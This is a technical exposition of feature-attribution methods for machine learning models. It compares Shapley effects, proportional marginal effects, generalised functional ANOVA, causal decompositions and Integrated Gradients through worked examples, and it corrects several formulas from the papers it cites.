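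Drawing absent features independently of the present ones does not guarantee that the component variances sum to the output variance. For f = x₁, it correctly gives x₁ as the only component. But for f = x₁ + x₂, the components x₁ and x₂ each have variance 1, while the output has variance 3.8. The remaining 1.8 is twice their covariance, which belongs to neither feature alone. The methods below differ mainly in what they do with it.

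### Shapley effects with dependent features

The Shapley effect divides the variance that each coalition explains, using conditional averages. In the example v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = r² and v({1, 2}) = 1. If x₁ joins first, it adds 1 and x₂ then adds 0. If x₂ joins first, it adds r² and x₁ then adds 1 − r². Averaging the two orderings gives

effect of x₁ = 1 − r²/2, effect of x₂ = r²/2

With r = 0.9 these are 0.595 and 0.405.

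Owen and Prieur argue for Shapley effects because these effects exist for any model whose output has finite variance, however the features depend on each other. The effects add up to that variance, and none is negative, because learning one more feature cannot reduce the variance explained.

The link with local attributions also holds when features are dependent. For any coalition S, the covariance of the conditional average F_S with f equals the variance of F_S. By linearity, the covariance of a feature's local Shapley value with the output is therefore its Shapley effect, provided the local values come from the conditional game. Here those values are x₁ − 0.45x₂ and 0.45x₂, and their covariances with the output x₁ are 0.595 and 0.405.

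The drawback is that x₂ receives about 40% of the variance even though the model ignores it. Owen and Prieur accept this. They consider f = 10⁶x₁ + x₂ with x₁ = 10⁶x₂, where x₁ has both the larger coefficient and the larger variance. The two Shapley effects are still equal, which Owen and Prieur find reasonable because the output can be written as a function of either feature alone. Any two features that determine each other likewise have equal Shapley effects.

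### The objection from Verdinelli and Wasserman

Other statisticians had recommended Shapley values to handle correlated features because, when two predictive features are identical, total indices give both zero while Shapley values give both the same positive amount. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, agree with the arithmetic but doubt that Shapley values solve the problem of correlation.

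They compare the Shapley value with LOCO ("leave out covariates"), the increase in squared prediction error when we drop a feature and predict as well as possible from the others. This is the numerator of the total index. Their test model is βx₁ + γx₂ + … + γx_d plus noise, where all d features have variance 1. When the features are independent, both measures give x₁ its squared coefficient. When the features are all identical, LOCO is 0 for x₁ whether x₁ has the only nonzero coefficient or the only zero coefficient. The Shapley value of x₁ is β²/d in the first case, which is close to 0 when there are many features, but it can be large in the second.

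They give that last value as γ²d², which cannot be right. The features together explain a variance of (d − 1)²γ², and identical features share it equally, so x₁ receives (d − 1)²γ²/d. With ten features and γ = 1, this is 8.1 out of 81, while their formula gives 100. The objection still holds with the corrected value, because x₁ receives a tenth of the variance in this example even though it does not affect the output.

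Verdinelli and Wasserman also question the axioms. They ask why importance should depend on every submodel, when most submodels predict badly, and why it should add up at all when features interact. And they see no clear meaning in a Shapley value of, say, 7.2, whereas LOCO is the error that dropping a feature would cause. In place of the Shapley axioms they suggest three others:

1. A feature's importance is zero exactly when the regression function does not depend on it.
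2. The importance does not depend on how the feature is related to the other features.
3. In a linear model the importance is the squared coefficient.

"Decorrelated LOCO" satisfies all three. It is the value LOCO would take if the feature were independent of the others, divided by the feature's variance. In our example it is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. But it averages over combinations of feature values that hardly occur in the data, where estimates of the regression function are poor. In a simulation in which one feature was roughly three times the square of another, the estimate was far too small. Verdinelli and Wasserman call the correction a "Faustian bargain" and recommend a simpler one, which divides LOCO by the part of the feature's variance that the other features do not explain. For x₁ this ratio is 0.19/0.19 = 1.

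The trade-off is different for a trained network because we can run it on any combination of features, so we don't need to estimate a regression function. The remaining question is whether the network's outputs on unnatural inputs mean anything. The same question arose with the marginal game for single predictions.

The objection to additivity is weaker than the one about correlation, because here too the user wants to divide a total, which LOCO does not do. Owen and Prieur answer the correlation objection by saying that the Shapley effect measures how informative a feature is about the output, and x₂ is highly informative about x₁. This is a good defence of the value 0.405, as long as nobody reads it as a measure of what the model uses.

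### Proportional marginal effects

*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) keeps the nonnegative shares that add up to the variance, but gives unused features zero. The method still averages a feature's marginal contributions over orderings, but weights each ordering in proportion to 1 divided by the product of the values of all the coalitions formed as features are added in that order.

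They apply this rule to the second variance game from the independent case, in which w(S) is the average variance that remains when we know every feature outside S. In the example, w({1}) = 0.19, w({2}) = 0 and w({1, 2}) = 1. The ordering that starts with x₁ has weight 1/0.19. The ordering that starts with x₂ would have weight 1/0, so it gets all the weight in the limit as w({2}) goes to 0. In that ordering x₂ adds 0 and x₁ adds 1, so the proportional marginal effects are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

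Both variance games have the same Shapley values, but the choice of game matters for proportional weights, which would give x₁ 0.55 and x₂ 0.45 if applied to the explained variance.

With two features, the rule divides the variance in proportion to the total indices. For a linear model β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ with our normal features, these indices are proportional to β₁² and β₂², so the correlation does not affect the shares. If f = 10x₁ + x₂, the proportional marginal effects are 99% and 1%, while the Shapley effects are 58% and 42%.

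The method no longer guarantees that features share equally the variance they produce together, even when they are independent. In the earlier example, 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₂x₃ with independent ±1 features, the Shapley effects were 4, 3 and 2. The proportional marginal effects are 4, 2.78 and 2.22, so feature 3 gets more than half of the interaction variance although it has no effect of its own. Of the four Shapley axioms, the method violates only linearity.

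Herin and colleagues prove that, if no feature is a function of the others, the features with a zero share are exactly those not needed to compute the output. The assumption is necessary. For f = x₁, the shares of x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 0 at every correlation below 1, but if x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, their formula gives each feature 1/2. This agrees with the earlier proof that which of two identical features a model uses cannot be determined from the data alone. When the correlation r is close to 1, the result depends on very small numbers. At r = 0.999, the total index of x₁ is only 0.002, and an estimate has to be precise enough to distinguish it from x₂'s total index of 0.

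Herin and colleagues recommend computing both the Shapley effect and the proportional marginal effect. They illustrate this with the model x₁ + x₂, where an unused x₃ has correlation ρ with x₁. The Shapley effect of x₃ is ρ²/4 of the variance, and its proportional marginal effect is 0. From the two values together, a user can conclude that x₃ carries information about the output but isn't needed to compute it.

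### Generalised functional ANOVA

We can also change the decomposition itself to handle dependent features, as Hooker's generalised functional ANOVA does. It requires each component to be uncorrelated with functions of only some of its features, a condition called hierarchical orthogonality. The components of x₁ and x₂ can still correlate with each other, since neither feature set contains the other.

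For f = x₁, the only components that meet the requirement are x₁, 0 and 0. Suppose a second decomposition existed, and let h₁, h₂ and h₁₂ be the differences between the two. These add up to zero, so h₁ + h₂ = −h₁₂. Since h₁₂ is uncorrelated with h₁ and h₂, it is uncorrelated with −h₁₂, so it must be zero. Then h₁(x₁) = −h₂(x₂). With a correlation below 1, every combination of x₁ and x₂ is possible, so the two sides can be equal only if both are constant. Each averages to zero, so both are zero.

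The components alone do not determine the shares, because their covariances must also be divided. The natural choice is the covariance rule mentioned earlier, which gives each component its covariance with the output and can produce negative shares. For f = x₁ − x₂/2, whose variance is 0.35, the rule gives x₁ a share of 0.55 and −x₂/2 a share of −0.2.

| Measure, as a share of variance | x₁, for f = x₁ | x₂, for f = x₁ | x₁, for f = x₁ − x₂/2 | x₂, for f = x₁ − x₂/2 |
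| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-order index | 1 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| Total index | 0.19 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Shapley effect | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Proportional marginal effect | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Generalised ANOVA, by covariance | 1 | 0 | 1.57 | −0.57 |

Owen and Prieur consider negative shares a serious defect. If we added a feature that the model ignores, its share of zero would rank above the −0.57 of a feature the model uses.

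They also object that the theory covers too few distributions. Chastaing and colleagues proved in 2012 that the decomposition exists when the joint density is everywhere at least some fixed fraction of the product of the marginal densities. Correlated normal features fail this condition, because the ratio of the joint density to that product shrinks towards zero far from the diagonal. So does any distribution in which some combination of values never occurs, although each value does. The condition isn't necessary, though, because the features in our example fail it and their decomposition is still easy to write down.

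### Explicit components for dependent features

Until recently nobody had a general formula for these components. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, give one for categorical features. They build each component from functions that they divide by the probability of the feature values involved. For two features equal to ±1, the function for the pair is

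x₁x₂ / p(x₁, x₂)

where p is the probability of the combination. To check hierarchical orthogonality, multiply this by any function g(x₁) and average. The average weights each combination by p, which cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of x₁x₂g(x₁) over all combinations. For each x₁, the terms for x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1 cancel, so the sum is zero. The coefficients of these functions then come from a system of linear equations.

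The decomposition is exact and unique if every combination of values can occur. Otherwise, several decompositions fit the same model. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are never both 1, a constant plus one function of each feature can reproduce any model on the three remaining combinations, so the interaction is redundant. The orthogonality argument also fails, because when x₁ = 1, the x₂ = 1 term that would cancel the x₂ = 0 term is missing. The pair's function now averages −1, whatever the probabilities. Ferrere and colleagues claim hierarchical orthogonality for arbitrary dependence, but this case suggests that it can be relied on only when every combination can occur or when the redundant interactions are left out.

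Real data sets usually have holes, which are combinations of feature values that never occur. In a mushroom data set with 22 features, only 8,124 of roughly 10¹⁴ combinations occur, and single-feature components reproduced the model's output almost perfectly. On poker hands, the single-feature components explained only 0.3% of the variance. For the poker model, 5,000 functions were kept and the unexplained remainder was divided equally among all the features. The equal division restores efficiency, but it can assign variance to a feature the model does not use.

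In one demonstration, Ferrere and colleagues explain the probability that a neural network assigns to "3" when given an image of an "8". The network was trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, with each image's 784 pixels reduced to black or white. Pixels on the right, where the two digits overlap, raise the probability, and pixels on the left, which close the loops of the "8", lower it. The explanation is approximate because they searched for interactions only among neighbouring pixels and stopped at a fixed number of functions.

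| Functions kept | Time | Share of variance explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 674 (single pixels only) | 10 seconds | 54% |
| 2,500 | 90 seconds | 77% |
| 5,000 | 5 minutes | 83% |
| 10,000 | 15 minutes | 86% |

Even the largest run leaves 14% of the variance unexplained. The components are also not unique, because only 60,000 of the 2⁷⁸⁴ possible images were observed.

Ferrere and colleagues cover continuous features in a second paper, *Generalized Functional ANOVA*. They replace the signs with Legendre polynomials, a standard family of polynomials on the interval from −1 to 1, and divide by the density of the features involved. The same orthogonality proof works because every Legendre polynomial except the constant one integrates to zero. They also prove that these functions represent every finite-variance model uniquely, and that small changes in the coefficients make only small changes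 in the model.

The theorem assumes that the features lie in a bounded box and that their joint density has an upper bound and a positive lower bound. This excludes the correlated normal example. Truncating both features at ±3 would make the theorem apply, but the density at the corner (3, −3) would be about 10⁻³⁹ of its peak, so the stability guarantee would be far too weak to be useful. Ferrere and colleagues also provide a simple estimator but leave its large-sample accuracy to later work. In their experiments, components with one or two features often captured most of the variance.

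### Oblique projections inside a network

Those constructions treat the model as a black box. *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026) instead uses the fact that the last layer of most networks is linear, so the output before any softmax is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below. For each feature, the method runs the network on inputs where every other feature is zero, then on inputs where only that feature is zero. The activations from each set of runs define a space of output vectors, with one entry per example, that the last layer could produce from them.

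They then project the network's predictions onto the feature's own space, parallel to the space of the other features. This oblique projection works like multiple regression. In our example, suppose the last hidden layer holds just x₁ and x₂. An ordinary projection of the output onto x₂ gives 0.9x₂. The oblique projection moves parallel to x₁ and gives 0, so x₂ gets no credit for its correlation with x₁. The result for each feature is a curve showing its contribution at every value, with a remainder for interactions.

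The projection is unique if the two spaces share only the zero vector. When they overlap, Caicedo and colleagues use regularisation to choose the smallest solution, which is a convention. Setting the other features to zero can produce very unlikely combinations of features, although they write that the method avoids these. Given x₁ = 3, our x₂ averages 2.7 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so the input (3, 0) is more than six standard deviations from that average.

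They tested the method on a synthetic function, |x₁| + x₂³ + e^(x₃) + sin(2x₄), with an unused fifth feature. The method's curves scored 0.989 out of 1 for agreement with the true ones, against 0.966 for a common approximation of SHAP. The function has no interactions, so the test is weak evidence of how well the method separates interactions from the effects of single features. The curves also don't settle how to divide the variance, because the covariances between the contributions of correlated features still have to be assigned.

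### Variance and causes

If we know why two features are correlated, we can use that to divide the variance. Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, give the example of a video and an unauthorised copy on the same platform. They argue that the original deserves all the credit, even though the contents are identical. Their method takes a causal graph and credits each feature only with its own noise, the part of it that its causes do not determine. To measure this, we redraw one feature's noise, update the features that depend on it, and divide half the mean squared change in the output by the output's variance.

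If x₁ causes x₂ in the normal example, redrawing the noise in x₂ leaves f = x₁ unchanged, so x₁ gets a share of 1 and x₂ gets 0. If x₂ causes x₁, with x₁ equal to 0.9x₂ plus independent noise, then x₁ gets 0.19 and x₂ gets 0.81. These shares are the marginal contributions from the two orderings, and averaging them gives the Shapley effects of 0.595 for x₁ and 0.405 for x₂. A user who knows which feature causes the other has no reason to average over both orderings.

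Besides the graph, Gao and Zhao assume that an individual's rank on each variable, relative to others with the same causes, would stay the same if those causes changed. Data cannot fully reveal what would have happened to the same individual under other circumstances, so without this assumption the data generally determine only a range for each share.

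## Choosing between Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley values

The baseline game switches each feature from its reference value to its actual value in one step. A continuous feature, such as the brightness of a pixel, can also change gradually, and a second extension of the Shapley value follows this change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced it to machine learning as Integrated Gradients. Both methods need a baseline and satisfy efficiency, linearity, symmetry and the unused-feature property, but they often give different attributions.

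### Integrating the gradient

The gradient of a network gives the rate ∂f/∂xᵢ at which the output changes with each feature. For a linear model, multiplying each rate by the feature's change from its baseline gives the right attribution. For a network this can fail, because the output may be flat at the input. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the gradient at the input is zero, so the feature would get an attribution of zero even though it raised the output by 1.

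Integrated Gradients instead averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline b to the input x:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average gradient, 1/2, times the distance, 2, gives the correct attribution of 1.

Efficiency follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(t) = f(b + t(x − b)) be the output a fraction t of the way from b to x. By the chain rule, g′(t) is the sum of (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ over all features. Integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions, which therefore equals g(1) − g(0) = f(x) − f(b).

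The same proof works for a curved path γ(t) from b to x if feature i receives the integral of ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) × γᵢ′(t). Attributions of this kind are called path methods. Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal of the box that has b and x at opposite corners. Changing one feature at a time follows the edges of the box, and the change in f along each edge is that feature's marginal contribution. Baseline Shapley values average these path attributions over all d! orders of the features.

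The two methods agree if f contains only products of different features. In the running example 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₂x₃, with baseline zero, both give 2, 2 and 1 at (1, 1, 1). They can differ when a feature enters nonlinearly. Take f = x₁x₂² at (1, 1) with baseline zero. Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal, where both features equal t and the derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are t² and 2t². Integrating these from 0 to 1 gives attributions of 1/3 and 2/3. Baseline Shapley values give each feature 1/2, because f is zero when either feature is at its baseline, so the pair has a dividend of 1, which is split equally.

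For any product of powers with baseline zero, Integrated Gradients divides the output among the features in proportion to their exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025) consider a function of the form x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with both features equal to 2, in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. Integrated Gradients assigns x₁ 100/101 of the output, while the baseline Shapley value assigns it half. They call the equal split naive, given the structure of the function. The equal split makes more sense if the question is what happens when a feature is missing, because setting either feature to zero reduces the output to zero.

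### The Shapley value of very small players

The formula comes from Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley's 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*, which extends the Shapley value to games where each player is negligibly small. Economists used the formula to divide costs among customers, where xᵢ is the amount that customer i demands, f is the cost of meeting all the demands, and the baseline is zero demand.

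Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two methods by dividing each feature's change from the baseline b to the input x into m equal steps and treating every step as a player. Each ordering of the players gives a path from b to x that changes one feature at a time. As m grows, the paths from random orderings concentrate around the straight line from b to x, which is the path Integrated Gradients uses. For a smooth function, the sum of the Shapley values of a feature's steps therefore approaches that feature's Integrated Gradients attribution.

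We can watch this happen for x₁x₂². One step of feature 1 adds (1/m) × (k/m)², where k is the number of feature 2's steps that came before it. In a random ordering, k is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. Adding up the m steps, feature 1 receives

1/3 + 1/(6m)

on average. With m = 1 this is the baseline Shapley value of 1/2, with m = 10 it is 0.35, and in the limit it is 1/3. So the disagreement comes down to whether a feature arrives whole or in pieces.

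### Proportionality

For f = (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), again with baseline zero, the total to attribute is 64. Along the straight path (t, 3t), both partial derivatives equal 3(4t)² = 48t², which integrates to 16 over t from 0 to 1. Multiplying by the distances 1 and 3 gives Integrated Gradients of 16 and 48. In the baseline game, x₁ alone gives 1 and x₂ alone gives 27, which leaves a dividend of 36 for the pair. Each feature gets half of the dividend, so the Shapley values are 19 and 45.

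Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values if f depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Unlike baseline Shapley values, Integrated Gradients satisfies this, because every feature then has the same derivative.

The requirement is easy to defend in cost sharing. Suppose four identical units cost 64, and a small customer buys one while a large customer buys three. Each unit should cost 16, but under the Shapley value, the small customer pays 19 and the large customer pays 15 per unit, or 45 in all. If the large customer registered as three customers with one unit each, they would pay 16 each, or 48 in all, so the bill depends on how the customers register.

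Something similar happens when a user merges pixels into patches. Integrated Gradients always gives a patch the sum of what its pixels would receive separately, but baseline Shapley values generally do not. For example, suppose a model outputs the cube of the sum of four pixels, each with brightness 1 and baseline 0. Each pixel's baseline Shapley value is 16, but if three of them are merged into a patch, the patch gets 45 rather than 48.

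Still, proportionality makes sense only if the features share a unit. It is hard to see what it would mean for an age and an income, for example. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it seems more natural for costs than for networks.

### Demand monotonicity and changes of units

Demand monotonicity requires that if f never decreases when feature i increases, then raising xᵢ with everything else fixed never lowers feature i's attribution. Baseline Shapley values satisfy this because each marginal contribution is an output with xᵢ minus an output with bᵢ, and raising xᵢ never lowers the first output.

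Integrated Gradients violates it. Let f be the smaller of x₁ and x₂, with baseline zero and x₂ = 1. If x₁ = 0.9, then x₁ is the smaller feature along the whole line and receives the full 0.9. If x₁ = 2, then x₂ is the smaller and receives the full 1, leaving x₁ with nothing. Raising x₁ has raised the output and wiped out its own attribution. The baseline Shapley value of x₁ rises from 0.45 to 0.5, because the features always share this output equally. (For the same function at (5, 1), Sundararajan and Najmi print baseline Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but their definition gives 1/2 each.)

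Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective, since one can reasonably give all the credit to the bottleneck. It is harder to defend the sudden drop in the attribution of x₁ from 0.99 to 0 as x₁ rises from 0.99 to 1.01. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that the attributions change at a bounded rate if the gradient does, but that this guarantee can fail for networks with ReLU or max functions.

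Both methods satisfy affine scale invariance. Multiplying a feature by a nonzero constant or adding a constant to it, as in converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the attributions unchanged, provided we also convert the baseline and adjust the model to match. Under Integrated Gradients, a conversion that doubles a feature's distance from the baseline also halves the derivative with respect to that feature, and the path from the baseline to the input remains a straight line.

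Like Shapley effects, baseline Shapley values stay the same under any one-to-one relabelling of a feature. Integrated Gradients attributions can change if the relabelling is nonlinear. For example, if x₂ is never negative, we can replace it with z = x₂² and rewrite the model x₁x₂² as x₁z. The outputs are the same, but the two features' shares of the attribution change from 1/3 and 2/3 to 1/2 each. Similarly, entering income as a logarithm instead of in dollars can change its attribution. Anyone using Integrated Gradients should therefore have some reason to think that equal steps on the chosen scale are comparable.

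### Attributions that depend on how the network is written

Implementation invariance requires that two networks receive the same attributions if they return the same output for every input, even if their architectures or parameters differ. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that training may end at either of two such parameter settings by chance, and an explanation should not depend on which. Baseline Shapley values satisfy this requirement because they use only the network's outputs. Integrated Gradients also satisfies it, because the gradient depends only on the function the network computes.

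Deep SHAP, the fast version for neural networks that Lundberg and Lee proposed alongside SHAP, violates it by applying Shapley values one layer at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with x₁x₂x₃, where all features equal 1 and the baseline is zero. Suppose the network first computes x₁x₂ and then multiplies the result by x₃. At the last layer, the product x₁x₂ and the feature x₃ receive 1/2 each. At the layer below, x₁ and x₂ split the product's half, so they receive 1/4 each.

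| Calculation | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer by layer, for (x₁x₂)x₃ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Layer by layer, for x₁(x₂x₃) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value of the whole function | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Every row adds up to 1, so checking the sum would not reveal the problem. Symmetry also fails. The same problem can occur without multiplication. If a network takes the largest of three equal values in two stages, as two pooling layers might, using Shapley values to divide the credit at each stage gives the same attributions of two quarters and a half.

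Gradients don't depend on the network's layout because the chain rule guarantees that derivatives passed back through the layers combine into the derivative of the whole function. Shapley values have no such rule, so when the last layer counts x₁x₂ as one player, passing that player's share back to x₁ and x₂ cannot undo the grouping. According to Sarpong and Commey, the propagation rule on which Deep SHAP builds converges to Integrated Gradients as the change in the input becomes small, so the dependence on layout comes from taking large steps.

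Speed is one reason to accept the flaw. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, extend the method to chains of different models and report explanations similar in quality to those of black-box methods, computed about ten times faster. The method also works when different companies own the models in the chain. A bank whose loan model uses another firm's credit score can pass the score's attribution back to that firm, and neither has to share its model. The resulting numbers are not Shapley values of the whole chain, so the bank should not defend them with the Shapley axioms.

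### The dispute over uniqueness

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed in 2017 that path methods are the only methods that satisfy efficiency, linearity, implementation invariance and the unused-feature property. They also claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. A method preserves symmetry if it gives two features equal attributions whenever swapping them never changes f and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline. They conceded that averages over several paths, such as baseline Shapley values, also satisfy all these axioms.

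"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" takes its claim about path methods from a theorem that Eric Friedman proved for cost sharing in 2004. Lundstrom and colleagues found that the theorem does not carry over to neural networks. In cost sharing, costs never fall when demand rises and nobody pays a negative share, but a network's output can fall and its attributions can be negative. Without those restrictions, paths that double back also satisfy the axioms. For example, let f = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0), and follow the path from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1) and finally to (1, 0). Feature 1 receives 1 because it rises while x₂ = 1, and feature 2 receives −1 because it then falls while x₁ = 1. Every path that moves each feature only towards its final value gives both features zero here, so no average of such paths could give this result.

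The repair is to add an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if f never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. The methods that satisfy this axiom along with efficiency, linearity and the unused-feature property are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths never double back, at least for functions with continuous derivatives. In 2022 Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether anything other than an average of path methods could satisfy the original axioms. The old claim still appears in places, such as the online post *Interpretability*, which starts from it to sketch a proof that Integrated Gradients is the only method consistent under changes of coordinates.

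The symmetry claim was refuted separately. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) describes a path that is straight when the symmetry condition applies and bends otherwise. Because the condition doesn't constrain the other cases, this path also satisfies it. The example is artificial, and the paper recommends keeping straight lines as the simplest choice.

In 2020 Sundararajan and Najmi considered methods that satisfy efficiency, linearity, symmetry, affine scale invariance and the unused-feature property. They claimed that baseline Shapley is the only such method with demand monotonicity, and Integrated Gradients the only one with proportionality. They prove this by writing any attribution problem as the difference of two cost-sharing problems. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that this proof has the same gap, since a method for networks may give negative shares on a cost-sharing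 problem. They also showed that adding non-decreasing positivity as an axiom closes the gap. With that axiom added, no method can satisfy both proportionality and demand monotonicity along with the other axioms.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then characterised Integrated Gradients in four ways.

| Requirements | Why baseline Shapley values fail | ReLU networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single path that never doubles back, symmetry, affine scale invariance | They average many paths | Covered |
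| Efficiency, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality | 19 and 45 are not in the ratio 1 to 3 | Covered |
| Efficiency, linearity, unused-feature property, symmetric monotonicity | 19 and 15 per unit, for equally steep features | Covered with an added or adapted axiom |
| Products of powers shared by exponent, continuity under Taylor approximation | 1/2 and 1/2 for x₁x₂² | Only as a limit |

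Affine scale invariance rules out the bending path because it requires the path to keep the same shape for all inputs and baselines. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one function is at least as steep in feature j as another is in feature i everywhere between baseline and input, then feature j's attribution per unit of change is at least as large as feature i's. The usual form of this condition needs derivatives everywhere, which ReLU networks don't have. For these networks, one can either add non-decreasing positivity or restate the condition with small finite differences.

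The characterisation by exponents applies to analytic functions, meaning those that a Taylor series can represent, such as networks with sigmoid activations. ReLU has a corner at zero, so it is not analytic. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace it with softplus, the smooth function ln(1 + e^(αz))/α. As α grows, softplus approaches ReLU, and the Integrated Gradients of the smoothed network approach those of the original.

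The results for ReLU networks all require the gradient to exist at almost every point of the line. This can fail in ordinary cases. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two pixel values. If the pixels are equally bright and the baseline is black, they are tied along the whole line, and Integrated Gradients is undefined. The softplus version gives each pixel half. But common software sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0, so it would give everything to pixel 2 if the network computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, and everything to pixel 1 if it computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. Both formulas compute the same function, so the computed attributions violate implementation invariance at such ties.

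These uniqueness theorems are correct but less persuasive than they sound. The proportionality axiom nearly describes the straight-line path that Integrated Gradients follows, and the rule about exponents directly describes how the method treats polynomials. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists and treat the less common axioms as a guide to where Integrated Gradients is suitable.

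The choice of path is also open. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that once the user fixes a path, the integral along it is the only attribution that satisfies a set of axioms, but those axioms do not determine the path. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) stresses that the path decides which regions of the model enter the explanation. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the network to reduce noise, and it preserves symmetry. But two networks then have different paths, so linearity can fail: averaging their attributions need not give the attributions of their average. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) adds a causal graph but keeps linearity, because the added factors depend on the graph, not the network.

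### What speaks for each method in practice

Integrated Gradients takes less computation than baseline Shapley values when there are many features. Sundararajan and colleagues put it at 20 to 300 gradient calculations, whatever the number of features. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a single ordering in the Shapley calculation takes 10,000 runs of the network. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same integral as Integrated Gradients to 10,000 simulated agents. With ten features the advantage disappears, because the baseline game has only 1,024 coalitions. Integrated Gradients also requires gradients, so it can't be used on tree ensembles or on networks that the user can only query.

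The two methods run the network on different artificial inputs. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients uses darker copies of the image, while baseline Shapley values use patchworks of black and original pixels, which are probably less like the images the network was trained on. The comparison is less clear for text, because a network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the points Integrated Gradients uses between a word and the baseline usually don't correspond to any word.

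Baseline Shapley values are the better choice for features that are either present or absent, such as holding a driving licence. If x₁ and x₂ can only be 0 or 1, then x₁x₂ and x₁x₂² give the same output for every possible input. Baseline Shapley values at (1, 1) are 1/2 and 1/2 for both. Integrated Gradients gives 1/2 and 1/2 for x₁x₂ but 1/3 and 2/3 for x₁x₂², because it averages gradients over fractional values that these features cannot take.

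Integrated Gradients suits the activations inside a network because they are continuous and the choice of axes for describing them can be arbitrary. Its straight path between two sets of activations passes through the same points whatever axes we use, while the edges of the box, which baseline Shapley values follow, change with the axes.

When there are few features and gradients are available, a user can compute both attributions. If they differ, the output must respond nonlinearly to at least one feature somewhere between the baseline and the input. To start looking for where, the user can plot the output along the straight line from the baseline to the input, which takes little computation.

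## Deciding where interactions between features go

An attribution with one number per feature needs a rule for handling joint effects. In the running example, f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₂x₃ with independent ±1 features, the term 2x₂x₃ depends on features 2 and 3 together, and the model doesn't determine how much of it is due to either one. A user can leave the interaction out, split it between the two features, or count it in full for both. Reporting interactions among a few features as separate numbers avoids this choice for those interactions, but the user still faces it for interactions among more features.

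### Pure, partial and full effects

Fumagalli and colleagues call the three options the pure, partial and full effect of a feature. In terms of the dividends m(S),

pure effect of i = m({i})

partial effect of i = the sum of m(S)/|S| over every S that contains i

full effect of i = the sum of m(S) over every S that contains i

The partial effect is the Shapley value. As in the film review example, the pure effect is measured by giving the model the feature alone, and the full effect by deleting the feature from the complete input. Partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction at each value of a feature, display pure effects. Occlusion, which covers part of an image and records the drop in the output, measures full effects. When the total is a variance and the features are independent, the pure, partial and full effects are the first-order Sobol index, the Shapley effect and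 the total Sobol index, each before dividing by the variance.

The table gives the three effects of features 1, 2 and 3 at two inputs that differ only in x₃.

| Effect | At (1, 1, 1) | Sum | At (1, 1, −1) | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure | 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 2, 1, 0 | 3 |
| Partial (Shapley) | 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 2, 0, −1 | 1 |
| Full | 2, 3, 2 | 7 | 2, −1, −2 | −1 |

The predictions are 5 and 1, so only the Shapley values satisfy efficiency. Separability requires a feature's score to depend only on that feature's value. The Shapley values violate this requirement because the score of feature 2 drops from 2 to 0 although x₂ is the same in both inputs. Only the pure effects satisfy it. The full effects satisfy neither requirement, but they are useful in practice for measuring how the prediction changes when one feature is missing.

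When a model has an interaction, no method of scoring single features can make each score depend only on its own feature and also make the scores add up to the prediction minus a constant. If the scores did both, the model would be a sum of one-feature functions, which a model with an interaction is not.

The equal split is easiest to defend when a joint effect needs all of its features. *HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that recognises a face from three image patches showing an eye, a nose and a mouth. Masking any one of the patches removes the joint effect, so we have no reason to favour one patch over another.

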